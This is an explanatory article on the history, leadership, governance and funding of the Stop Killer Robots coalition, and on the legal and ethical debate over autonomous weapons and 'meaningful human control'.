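# The Leaders of the Stop Killer Robots Coalition since 2013

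## Who founded the coalition, and why?

Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Seven organisations set it up in New York in October 2012 and launched it in London in April 2013 as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a name it kept until October 2021. Some of its founders had campaigned against landmines and cluster munitions. Others were academics who had been warning about military robots for several years, mostly among a small group of specialists.

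An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. People design, arm and deploy it, but they do not choose the individual target. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanization* (2023) explains that sensor processing determines what the weapon hits, where and when, so the person who activates it does not know any of these precisely. Remotely piloted drones are not autonomous weapons, because a human operator makes the decision to fire.

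*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2025) points out that the Pentagon, the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch all use some version of this definition, and that it covers systems that have existed for decades. A standard example is Phalanx, a naval defence system that can find, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself. In 2013, though, the coalition was worried about what might be developed next.

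The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' launch statement, *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), called for an international treaty and national laws to ban the development, production and use of these weapons before any army fielded them. The campaign has since made its demand more detailed. It now wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that operate without meaningful human control, and to regulate the rest.

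Two United Nations settings matter for such a treaty. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty whose members meet in Geneva to ban or restrict particular weapons. They decide by consensus, so one objecting state can stop a proposal. The General Assembly in New York decides by vote, and in December 2024 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots*. Russia, one of the three opponents, could have blocked the resolution alone in Geneva. An Assembly resolution does not bind states as a treaty does, but it can open talks that no single opponent can veto.

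### The landmine precedent

The campaigners among the founders had already seen their method, humanitarian disarmament, work. It seeks to ban or restrict a weapon because of the harm it does to people, whatever its military value. It had produced the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 and the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008, which covers bombs and shells that scatter many smaller ones. In both cases, a coalition of NGOs documented the injuries and pressed governments, and sympathetic states then negotiated a treaty outside the CCW, which meant opponents could not block it.

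Jody Williams was the founding coordinator of the first of these coalitions, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. She and the campaign shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize. Several of her later colleagues also had long experience in this work. Steve Goose, who directed the arms division of Human Rights Watch, chaired the combined landmine and cluster munition coalitions. Thomas Nash coordinated the Cluster Munition Coalition from 2004 to 2011, and Richard Moyes co-chaired it.

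Why expect the method to work on robots? The roboticist Noel Sharkey, Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, called it perhaps the most promising approach. He counted 133 signatories to the mine treaty and 107 states that had adopted the cluster munition one. The United States, Russia and China had stayed out of both, yet he saw little substantial use of either weapon since. (He was writing before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, in which both armies have used cluster munitions.)

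The landmine campaign was an imperfect model because landmines had maimed people whom campaigners could bring to meet diplomats, while autonomous weapons of the kind the coalition feared had no known victims in 2012. A closer precedent was the 1995 CCW protocol on blinding lasers, which outlawed a weapon in advance and which Human Rights Watch had also worked for. Rosert and Sauer, in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, later argued that the coalition had modelled its strategy on earlier successes without tailoring it to this issue. Frank Sauer had himself signed a call for a ban on armed autonomous robots in 2010.

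### Four academics in Sheffield

That call came from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at Sheffield, told a House of Lords committee that he first warned publicly about autonomous weapons in the Guardian in 2007. In September 2009 he met three others who shared his worries: Jürgen Altmann, a physicist and peace researcher at Dortmund; Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology at The New School in New York; and Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia. According to *Armed military robots* (Altmann, Asaro and colleagues, 2013), the four had read each other's papers beforehand, and one of them took part electronically. They noticed that American military roadmaps had featured autonomous weapons since the early 2000s and that governments had not discussed them internationally.

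ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) first called for a discussion. Its proposed agenda included a ban on armed autonomous systems, along with the principle that machines should not be allowed to decide to kill people. It also included limits on remotely controlled weapons, and bans on nuclear-armed unmanned systems and on robot weapons in space. This agenda was much wider than the one the coalition took up. In 2010, 21 participants in an ICRAC workshop in Berlin signed a longer statement calling for an outright prohibition, though other participants disagreed with its text or its strategy.

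### Could a robot obey the laws of war?

Sharkey's case against the weapons rests on two duties of anyone who attacks in war. Under distinction, attackers must aim at combatants, never at civilians or at soldiers who are wounded or have surrendered. Under proportionality, they must call off an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain.

Sharkey argued that autonomous weapons lacked three things they would need to distinguish civilians from combatants. Sensors in 2012 could tell that something was a human being, but not much more. Programmers had no definition of a civilian that they could turn into code, since the 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense and the 1977 protocol defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. Even with perfect sensors, a machine would still lack the everyday reasoning that soldiers use to understand a situation.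 He gave the example of the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database and dives on the radar if it is not friendly. The Harpy cannot tell whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or the roof of a school.

Sharkey split proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the munition that does the least damage around the target, and the US military already had software for it. Near a school with 200 children, such software might reduce the number killed from 200 to 50. The hard problem is deciding whether to strike at all, which Sharkey considered a qualitative judgement that an accountable commander has to make. He added that after a wrongful killing, nobody could say for certain whether the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or the officials who approved the weapon should answer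 for it.

The point about sensors has weakened the most, since machine vision has improved enormously since 2012. Sharkey suspected that human-level discrimination might be computationally intractable, but he would not rule out a surprise. His hard problem depends much less on the state of the technology. Human Rights Watch has continued to warn about the danger to civilians, most recently in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026).

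Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology with funding from the US Army, started from the same laws but reached a different conclusion. He observed that human soldiers have always broken them. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he argued that a robot could do better for several reasons. It need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. It feels no fear or anger, and it can combine more information, faster. It also need not distort new evidence to fit its expectations, a human failing that may have led the crew of the USS Vincennes to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. If robots did outperform soldiers, Arkin thought, there might even be a moral duty to use them. He reminded Human Rights Watch that it had made the same argument for using precision-guided bombs in cities.

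Arkin's claims were more modest than his critics sometimes allowed. He had tested his prototype only in simulation. He supported a moratorium but thought a ban premature, and in Arkin (2015) he confined the weapons to narrow missions alongside human soldiers, such as clearing rooms or guarding a perimeter. Robohub's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013) notes that in interviews in 2009, he and Sharkey agreed that autonomous robots were not ready for the battlefield. They disagreed about whether to rule them out before anyone knew how good they could get.

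Sharkey replied by criticizing the engineering of Arkin's "ethical governor", software meant to block unlawful attacks. It relied on information from other systems that nobody had yet built. Its "guilt" was a single number that went up when a human reported a violation, and the weapon stopped firing once the number passed a set threshold. Sharkey compared this to a thermostat, which nobody would call ethical for keeping a care home warm. He added that if soldiers behave badly, the remedy is better training and closer monitoring.

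All of that might apply to Arkin's software but not to its successors. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, avoided this weakness by separating the empirical question of whether a machine could make life-and-death decisions acceptably well from the moral question of whether it should make them at all. Even if a machine made them perfectly, the moral question would remain open. He argued that the laws of war are written for people who interpret and weigh. Under Red Cross guidance, for example, the tests for whether a civilian has joined the fighting are whether the act was likely to do enough harm, whether it would cause that harm directly, and whether the person meant it to support one side against the other. Each test requires someone to interpret intentions and circumstances.

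Asaro drew on this, and on the human rights to life and due process, for the principle he wanted at the centre of a treaty: nobody may take a human life without an informed and considered human decision in each use of force. Having a person at a screen is not enough, because an operator who must approve a stream of targets without time or information to think may be no better than an automaton. The proposal was unusual in arms control because it regulated how someone decides to attack, while earlier treaties dealt with a type of weapon and its effects.

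Anyone who holds this principle must be ready to forbid autonomous weapons even if they would kill fewer civilians than human soldiers would, which Arkin considers the decisive objection. Sparrow, Asaro's fellow founder, conceded in *Robots and respect* that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics had acknowledged. He still thought such targeting wrong because it fails to respect the humanity of the enemy, but he admitted that the strongest form of this argument depends on seeing the robot itself as doing the killing. Asaro, who now chairs ICRAC, was still presenting the ethical case against these weapons to General Assembly consultations in May 2025 (ICRAC, 2025).

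### From New York to London

The academics and the campaigners found each other gradually. Moyes, by then at the British group Article 36, approached ICRAC early on and talked to other NGOs about its concerns. Human Rights Watch made contact in February 2012. The next month Article 36 publicly called for a ban. Then, as Wareham, in *Passing the Baton*, recalls, Human Rights Watch invited a dozen activists to discuss what to do. They met in New York on 19 October 2012, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Our first year of campaigning* names the seven organisations they represented:

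- Human Rights Watch
- ICRAC
- Article 36
- IKV Pax Christi, a Dutch peace organisation that had co-founded the Cluster Munition Coalition
- Mines Action Canada, the Canadian partner of the landmine campaign
- the Nobel Women's Initiative, which Williams and five other women laureates had founded in 2006
- the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which works to eliminate weapons of mass destruction

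The seven formed a steering committee to govern the new coalition, with Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch as its coordinator. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom and the Association for Aid and Relief, a Japanese member of the landmine campaign, soon joined the committee, bringing it to nine groups. In November Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, the first detailed NGO report on the subject. Two days later the US Department of Defense issued its first policy on autonomy in weapons.

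Article 36 organised the launch. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign launch in London* reports that about 65 campaigners from 30 organisations met in London on 22 April 2013 to plan the coming year; the coalition's press release gives 60 people from 33 organisations. The next day there was a news conference, a briefing in Parliament and a talking robot in Parliament Square. Article 36's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London* (2013) reports that the robot was named David Wreckham and handed out bumper stickers. Lord West, a retired admiral, told the briefing that he found the idea of artificial intelligence choosing targets "quite abhorrent". The Ministry of Defence responded that it had no plans to replace skilled personnel with fully autonomous systems.

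Williams was the best-known person at these events. In a journal article in April 2011, eighteen months before the New York meeting, she had called for a ban on robotic weapons that attack and kill autonomously. In London she argued that letting machines make life-or-death decisions on the battlefield crossed a fundamental moral line. Sharkey appeared beside her, explained the technology and assured reporters that nobody was talking about the Terminator.

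Jody Williams and the Nobel Women's Initiative continued to lend their prestige to the coalition. More than twenty Nobel peace laureates supported it, according to the Nobel Women's Initiative's *Meet Jody Williams, Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*. ICRAC reported that when the CCW invited no women as experts to its first expert meeting on autonomous weapons in 2014, Williams led the protest and pointed to the many qualified women available. In October 2019, she appeared with Wareham and Liz O'Sullivan of ICRAC at a press conference at UN headquarters in New York, pictured in Common Dreams (2022).

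### Why the idea caught on in 2012

ICRAC had been saying much the same thing for three years. Before the issue gained wider attention, Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, had offered an explanation for its neglect. *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (Carpenter, 2011) compares landmines and blinding lasers, which attracted campaigns, with depleted uranium and autonomous weapons, which had not. Carpenter argued that a few highly connected organisations act as gatekeepers, and that a cause spreads when they adopt it, regardless of how good its first advocates' arguments are.

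Human Rights Watch adopted the cause the following year. Carpenter called its report, *Losing Humanity*, a watershed on the blog Duck of Minerva the day it appeared. She considered the presence or absence of Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross the most important factor in whether a weapons campaign became prominent. She also noticed that earlier critics had mixed autonomous weapons with drones and raised many concerns at once, while the report put the protection of civilians first, a concern military lawyers would recognise. In effect, the report put Sharkey's argument ahead of Asaro's.

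The timing fits her theory well, and she had published it beforehand, but this is only one case and other things were happening. The outgoing president of the Red Cross had spoken about autonomous weapons in September 2011, and Wareham remembers officials and serving officers being receptive and asking what had taken campaigners so long. Still, small details show the reach of a large organisation. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who already sat on one of Human Rights Watch's local committees, dates his own involvement to a "puzzling email" from the organisation in February 2013.

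The name drew mockery from the start, as the scientists had before it. The Register (2010) had dismissed Sharkey's "robofear" as something nobody serious paid attention to. In 2013 a writer at Forbes accused Human Rights Watch of "scare tactics", citing mainly the killer-robot label. Carpenter tested the charge by asking 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, using dry military wording for half of them and "lethal robots" or "killer robots" for the other half. She reported on Duck of Minerva that the difference was within the survey's margin of error. Most respondents opposed the weapons under either name, and nearly 40 per cent strongly opposed them. Her survey could not show whether the label made diplomats or officers take the subject less seriously. Campaigners had told her that they chose it mainly to interest the media, and she thought that had worked.

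## Who has run the coalition, and how has its leadership changed?

Three people have run Stop Killer Robots since the New York meeting of October 2012. Mary Wareham and Richard Moyes coordinated it while working for member organisations. Nicole van Rooijen, who started in January 2025 after a year without a coordinator, is the first to run it as head of its own staff. All three have answered to the steering committee.

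| Dates | Who ran the coalition | Post | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2012 to March 2021 | Mary Wareham | Coordinator | Human Rights Watch |
| March 2021 to January 2024 | Richard Moyes | Coordinator | Article 36 |
| January 2024 to January 2025 | The steering committee | None | None |
| Since January 2025 | Nicole van Rooijen | Executive director | Stop Killer Robots |

### Building the coalition under Wareham

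Wareham, a New Zealander, was advocacy director of Human Rights Watch's arms division in Washington. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Steering Committee*, she had played a central role in creating and monitoring the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions.

Wareham recalls that the coalition began with no money, staff or website. Stop Killer Robots' *Our team* identifies Isabelle Jones as the first full-time employee; she joined in June 2018, more than five years after the coalition began. Clare Conboy joined the same year and managed media and communications. In September 2020, Ousman Noor started work as government relations manager in Geneva, where the CCW meets.

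From 2018 the coalition also gave its members small grants to campaign in their own countries. It distributed $425,100 in the year to March 2021, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2020*. The Swedish section of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) used its first grant to produce a 30-page policy paper and won over two political parties. The Swedish government later announced that it would take a leading role in work for a ban. The coalition credits its campaigning for this, but offers no evidence about why the government made the decision.

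In November 2020, near the end of Wareham's time, the coalition wrote a new statement of its vision and values. It now opposed autonomous killing in policing and border control as well as in war, and it adopted the phrase "digital dehumanisation" for the use of technology to reduce people to data. Both ideas became much more prominent under her successors.

Wareham stepped down in March 2021. She had long planned to move back to New Zealand, and the pandemic hastened the move. She stayed at Human Rights Watch and kept working on the issue. When she addressed the CCW's annual meeting in November 2024, Human Rights Watch listed her as deputy director of its crisis, conflict and arms division.

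### Moyes and the new name

Article 36, the British group that had organised the London launch, took over coordination, with Moyes in charge. He gave the staff a larger public role. Under this approach, which the coalition called "one voice, many faces", the managers for outreach, government relations and media would lead in their own areas, with guidance from Article 36. By the end of 2021 the team had eight people.

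In October 2021, more than three years before van Rooijen arrived, the coalition dropped "Campaign to" from its name and launched a new website and video. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2021*, it wanted to make automated harm and digital dehumanisation accessible subjects for the public, politicians and journalists before a crucial period of campaigning. A CCW review conference was due that December.

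In the same month, the coalition and Amnesty International released a social media filter called "Escape the Scan", which led users to a petition for new international law. The petition collected 17,000 signatures in four weeks, a modest number given that Amnesty alone counts more than seven million people in its movement.

Moyes's other lasting addition was a research team. The coalition recruited it at the end of 2021 and officially launched it the next year as Automated Decision Research, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2022* (2024). Catherine Connolly managed the team, which monitors weapons with autonomous features and keeps a public database of what each government has said about a treaty. By March 2024 the database covered 186 states, and the team had classed 117 of them as supporters of a legally binding instrument. Journalists often repeat the coalition's figures.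 *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), for example, attributed a total of 130 supporters to the coalition. Campaign staff decide which diplomatic statements count as support.

In February 2023 campaigners met in San José, Costa Rica, for a conference on digital dehumanisation. *Stop Killer Robots Global Meeting Showcases Campaign's Strength*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, describes it as their first global meeting since the pandemic began. Moyes stepped down as coordinator in January 2024. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2023* gives no reason.

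For the next year, steering committee members coordinated the staff themselves. In April 2024 the coalition held a forum in Vienna alongside an Austrian government conference, and 180 people registered for the forum. That autumn, campaigners organised public actions in 11 cities before the General Assembly vote.

### Van Rooijen and the wider mandate

Wareham and Moyes had both come to the job from weapons campaigns, but Van Rooijen came from the International Committee of the Red Cross. In Stop Killer Robots' *Real Stories*, she says that she spent more than 15 years there working on the protection of civilians, in the field and in high-level negotiations. She had worked in Côte d'Ivoire, Colombia, Zimbabwe, Afghanistan, Gaza and Jordan, and her last post was head of protection for Asia and the Pacific. In the coalition's *Introducing our new Executive Director*, she says that her field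 experience taught her the human cost of war and the need for stricter observance of international law.

In her first year the coalition widened its work to include AI-enabled targeting, decision-support systems and, more broadly, the automation of harm by armed actors, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025*. A decision-support system analyses data and may recommend targets, but a person still decides whether to attack. It is therefore not an autonomous weapon, and a treaty limited to those weapons might not cover it. Late in 2025 the coalition published an interview about two such systems, Lavender and Habsora, and their reported use in Gaza.

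Van Rooijen connects these subjects through what she calls the "pipeline of harm". It starts when a company or government collects personal data without informed consent. The data is then misused to control people and fed into algorithms that can single out individuals as targets. The autonomous weapon is the last stage. She wants people who work on civilian AI and people who work on military AI to talk to each other, but she does not want the coalition to become expert in every stage. The treaty remains the main objective.

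There is a good argument for the change. If Asaro is right that having a person at a screen is not enough for human control, the coalition can hardly ignore systems that keep a person in the loop only formally.

The coalition risks losing the focused message that Carpenter had noticed in the 2012 Human Rights Watch report. A campaign that starts with data collection has many more opponents and a longer list of remedies. It is too early to tell whether the coalition has lost any support for the treaty as a result.

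Van Rooijen has also sought support from investors. In the third quarter of 2025 the coalition and Etica Funds, an Italian fund manager, launched a statement for investors who support a treaty. The coalition presented it at a conference of the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, which brings together faith-based and other values-based investors.

### Who holds power

Stop Killer Robots (2023) described the steering committee as the coalition's governance board and principal decision-making body. The committee decides strategy and policy, and is responsible for membership, grants and staff. Each organisation on the committee sends one or two people, who meet online once a month and hold a strategy retreat once a year. Their subcommittees work on finance, staffing and diversity.

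Until 2025, the coordinator's employer also had a seat on this committee, so Human Rights Watch and then Article 36 ran the coalition while helping to supervise it. Van Rooijen's appointment separated the two roles, at least formally.

Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2024* names María Pía Devoto as chair of the committee and Peter Asaro as vice-chair. Devoto is an Argentine campaigner from SEHLAC, a network of Latin American and Caribbean organisations. In February 2020 she hosted an international meeting of the coalition in Buenos Aires, according to Notife's *Buenos Aires*. Asaro chairs ICRAC and is its liaison to the coalition.

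Asaro was still vice-chair in late 2025, but Devoto's position is less certain. In October 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* page listed organisations without naming a chair, and gave SEHLAC's representative as the Campaña Colombiana Contra Minas, the Colombian campaign against landmines.

The committee's membership has changed a good deal. Amnesty International and SEHLAC joined the original nine organisations, and then four left:

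- the Nobel Women's Initiative, in December 2020
- the Pugwash Conferences, in August 2021
- the Association for Aid and Relief, Japan, and WILPF, in the reorganisation of 2024

The coalition's annual reports record these departures without explaining them. Acheson (2025) writes in *Stopping Autonomous Violence at the UN and Beyond* that WILPF's disarmament programme served on the committee "for many years", but also gives no reason for its leaving. A seat takes time and money, and small organisations may have had other priorities, so these exits do not necessarily indicate a political quarrel.

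In autumn 2023, the coalition advertised for up to three new committee members, particularly groups from backgrounds underrepresented in disarmament. Two joined in 2024: the Cultural Youth Movement Education Foundation, which has members in nearly 90 Nigerian universities and colleges, and Protection, a disarmament group based in Egypt and France. The committee still had nine members. The other seven were Amnesty International, Article 36, Human Rights Watch, ICRAC, Mines Action Canada, PAX and SEHLAC.

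In May 2026 the coalition advertised for three more steering committee members. *Join our Steering Committee* calls for experience in data and digital rights and technical knowledge of AI, along with more traditional expertise in areas such as disarmament and international law. By October the committee had twelve members, including five of the seven founders. The newcomers were Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines and works on disarmament; Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organisation that had worked with the coalition for years; and Privacy International, which investigates government surveillance and the companies behind it. Privacy International is the clearest match for van Rooijen's wider mandate.

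### The dispute over Ousman Noor

The committee's responsibility for staff drew it into a public dispute in autumn 2023 over the firing of Noor, a human rights barrister who had been government relations manager for three years. *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots fired its government relations manager* (Poulson, 2023) set out Noor's case and printed emails from both sides. Jack Poulson disclosed that he ran Tech Inquiry, a non-profit that had been a member of the coalition.

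In the second week of October 2023, Noor was in New York lobbying for the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which Austria had tabled. On 14 October he posted a message on his personal Twitter account about food, water and power being cut off to people in Gaza. He also shared it in WhatsApp groups, including one he had created for the Costa Rica conference, and some of the recipients were diplomats he knew through his job.

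On 27 October the coalition gave Noor notice that his employment would end on 31 January 2024. According to Noor, the reason given in the notice was "undertaking personal communications to key organisational stakeholders on a sensitive political issue". Three days later Moyes emailed the members to say that Noor had left the staff team, and thanked him for his work. Noor replied the same day that he had not resigned and that the email was misleading.

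Noor said the coalition had punished him for condemning Israel's attacks on civilians, mainly to protect its relationship with Austria. On the day he received his notice, Austria had voted against a General Assembly call for a ceasefire. Poulson added that Austria had donated to Article 36.

After the article appeared, the coalition categorically denied on Twitter that anybody had lost a job for "expressing their views" on Israel and Palestine. Poulson thought this looked like misdirection, because the notice referred to Noor's messages about Gaza.

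Both statements could be literally true. An employer can object to staff sending political messages to their professional contacts, whatever the messages say, and the wording of the notice is consistent with that. The notice also shows that Noor would probably have kept his job if he had not sent these messages. The evidence for the claim about Austria is weaker. Poulson showed that the coalition had reasons to keep Austria's goodwill, but he gave no evidence that Austria had complained or that its opinion affected the decision.

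Noor appealed to the steering committee and asked for a public admission of wrongdoing and a transparent investigation of whether Austria had been a factor. The coalition's annual report lists him as government relations manager until January 2024, which matches the end date in his notice.

### PAX, Mines Action Canada and the regional members

Member organisations do much of the coalition's work. PAX, formerly IKV Pax Christi, follows weapons from development through investment and trade to use in war. In December 2020 it got 170 Dutch scientists to sign an open letter against autonomous weapons, which the newspaper Trouw and national radio covered. It also lobbied parties in the European Parliament over a 2020 resolution and pressed for a treaty that would guarantee meaningful human control.

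For most of its history, the coalition was not a legal entity, so it could not hold its own funds. Mines Action Canada acted as its legal and financial sponsor, received most of its money, and managed its finances and staffing. Human Rights Watch handled the much smaller amount that came from charitable giving.

The coalition set up a Swiss association in 2023, but the association had no money, staff or activities in 2024. It took over from Mines Action Canada only when it started operating in August 2025, with a secretariat in Geneva.

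SEHLAC, founded in 2008, has been the coalition's main network in Latin America. In 2020 it helped host an online conference for eight Central American and Caribbean countries, whose representatives committed to promoting a treaty at home. Its Colombian member presented the subject to Scouts in six countries, and in 2025 worked with SEHLAC and the Organization of American States to run a four-hour seminar in Bogotá for members of Congress and their advisers.

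Members elsewhere in Latin America and Africa have tried other approaches. TEDIC, a digital rights group in Paraguay, turned its office into a temporary museum of AI and automated violence, which more than 200 people visited. World BEYOND War's chapters in the Gambia and Cameroon held a youth forum. The coalition asks legislators to sign a pledge of support, and 41 from eight countries signed in 2025.

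### Members and money

When Wareham left in early 2021, she counted 172 member organisations in 62 countries. The coalition had 253 members in March 2024 and 301, in 76 countries, at the end of 2025. Joining is easy, though. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Become a member organisation*, any NGO that endorses the coalition's call and accepts its membership agreement and code of conduct may apply, and there is no fee. Some members are tiny, while Avaaz, which joined in 2024–25, has nearly 69 million members of its own.

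The coalition's small grants to members fell from $417,000 in 2021–22 to $232,280 in 2024–25, while its membership grew.

Nearly all the coalition's income has come from foundations. In the year to March 2021, they provided $1.13 million of its $1.16 million. Most of that passed through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation, an umbrella body that manages other people's donations. The original donors were an anonymous group of private individuals or bodies in Geneva, so the public cannot tell who was paying for most of the coalition's work. The coalition would have been in serious trouble if that group had stopped giving.

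The coalition's leaders recognised the danger and made finding more donors and securing multi-year funding their priority for 2025. A private Japanese donor, United Peace International, had already contributed, and by October 2026 the city and canton of Geneva were on the list of supporters. But the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation again provided most of the money in 2025. In autumn 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Latest news*, the coalition was looking for a head of communications and resource mobilisation, a post that combines publicity with fundraising.

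The Geneva association's first accounts, for 2025, show income of about 1.2 million Swiss francs: 720,939 in donations, 477,813 in grants and 475 in sales of services. It spent roughly 481,000 francs, including 110,662 on media and communications, 105,738 on staff and 68,351 on national programmes. Including financial income, it had a surplus of 734,763 francs. This is a poor guide to the surplus in a full year, because the association had been operating only since August.

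## What rules did its leaders propose, and how did they argue for them?

The coalition mainly proposes that people must keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, which means that somebody must understand and direct a weapon's use well enough to be responsible for each attack. Richard Moyes and his colleagues at Article 36 coined the phrase in 2013. Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer at Human Rights Watch and Harvard, made much of the legal case for a treaty. Ray Acheson of WILPF would go much further than the coalition.

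### Meaningful human control

In March 2013 a British defence minister promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. The next month, Article 36 replied in *Killer Robots* (2013) that the promise meant little until the government explained it, because even a fully autonomous weapon has somebody who sets the limits of its mission. In its doctrine, the Ministry of Defence had called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its sensors alone. The ministry thought this would be legal if the software could apply the laws of war.

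Article 36 asked for meaningful human control "over individual attacks" and set three requirements. The people planning an attack need adequate information about the area, the target, the aim and the weapon's likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

Moyes developed the idea with Heather Roff, a researcher at Oxford. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, started from two premises. Almost everybody rejects a machine that uses force with no human control at all. And a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding why, does not really control anything. They then listed what human control depends on:

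- **Technology:** it is predictable and reliable, and its users can find out why it acted as it did.
- **Information:** the user knows what the attack is for, how the weapon works and what is in the area.
- **Timely action:** a person starts the attack while the information is still current, and there is some way to intervene.
- **Accountability:** the commander answers for the attack, and the organisations that produce and maintain the weapon answer for their part.

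Roff and Moyes did not say how much of each would be enough. They considered that a political decision for states.

Their legal argument depends on the word "attack". The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to check the target and call off the attack if it would be unlawful. Those people are human beings, so Moyes concluded in Article 36 (2016) that a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement. But the law does not fix the size or length of an attack, which may include several strikes on several objects. Moyes feared that autonomous weapons would broaden the term until a commander could approve a whole operation at once, including strikes that would be illegal if considered separately.

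### One weapon, two attacks

Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) uses the example of sensor-fused weapons, such as the German SMArt 155 artillery shell. The commander chooses an area, and the weapon searches it for a signal such as the heat of an armoured vehicle's engine, then strikes the first object that matches. Heat is only an indirect sign of an enemy vehicle, so a tractor, a lorry or a school bus might match too.

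Suppose a commander uses such a weapon against a small field where an observer has just seen three enemy armoured vehicles. The weapon will search for a few minutes at most. The commander does not know which vehicle it will hit, but all three are lawful targets. She knows what triggers the sensor and how large the explosion will be, and the observer can tell her whether farm workers or houses are nearby. Little is likely to change before the weapon strikes or disables itself, so she can judge the risk to civilians.

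Suppose that engineers put the same sensor and warhead on an aircraft that can circle over a city for three days, which existing sensor-fused shells cannot do. The commander still knows what triggers the sensor and how large the explosion will be. But she cannot know which buses will pass underneath on the second day, or whether an enemy vehicle will be parked beside a hospital. The vehicle's crew may have surrendered by then, or her own orders may have changed. Her one decision to launch may lead to a series of attacks that she has never considered.

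The sensor is equally accurate in both cases, but the commander can foresee more in one than in the other, which is why Moyes wanted limits on area and duration. He allowed for terrain, since a large stretch of open sea may be easier to understand than a small area on land. Being able to recall the aircraft would help if somebody was watching and could still communicate with it.

A much better AI system might recognise the school bus and notice the hospital just before firing. That would answer many of the practical worries but not Moyes's legal argument, because he thinks the law requires a person to make the judgement, however well a machine might imitate it.

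### Is the phrase too vague?

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thought the phrase "meaningful human control" might conceal disagreement. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), they warned that without a definition it could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase". People would believe they had solved the problem when they had only moved the argument to the word "meaningful".

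Horowitz and Scharre also thought a definition could be too strict. In 2014 ICRAC proposed that a commander must have full awareness of the target area and a way to stop the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre replied that soldiers had lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers. At least 30 countries had defensive systems that could fire at incoming missiles and other threats without a person approving each shot. A rule that outlawed all of this would do little to help states identify what was new about autonomous weapons.

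Even so, they found the concept useful and preferred Article 36's standard of "adequate" information to ICRAC's. Their own definition requires that people make informed and conscious decisions about using a weapon, that they know enough to ensure the attack is lawful, and that the military has properly tested the weapon and trained its operators. They took the danger of unaccountable errors seriously, and cited the American Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 and killed the pilots.

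Horowitz and Scharre did not decide whether human control should be a new legal requirement or just a way of obeying existing ones. If it is only a way of obeying existing law, a machine that can obey that law doesn't have to meet any further requirement. Asaro's argument that a human must make the decision requires a separate rule.

The US Department of Defense words its requirement differently. Its *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which replaced a 2012 directive, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the US government explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is flexible because no single level suits every situation. For instance, a ship under missile attack may need to fire faster than a person could approve each shot. The directive also requires realistic testing, training and procedures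 for each system.

The US wording is much less specific about what a commander must know before an attack, and the Pentagon decides what is appropriate. Human Rights Watch complained in its *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) that the new version had not cleared up the ambiguity in the old one. The wording may soon have more legal force, because the Senate Armed Services Committee put it into a draft defence bill in June 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

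When critics called "meaningful human control" vague, Moyes answered that every alternative was vague too. With "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient", states would still have to work out what a person has to know and do. He had always meant the phrase to organise a negotiation, and he suspected that some diplomats disliked it partly because governments had not invented it.

The phrase "meaningful human control" worked very well as a way of getting states to talk. Within about a year, it was a major theme of the CCW's first expert meeting on autonomous weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini note in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that most delegations in the later CCW talks stressed human control, including many that had not endorsed the phrase.

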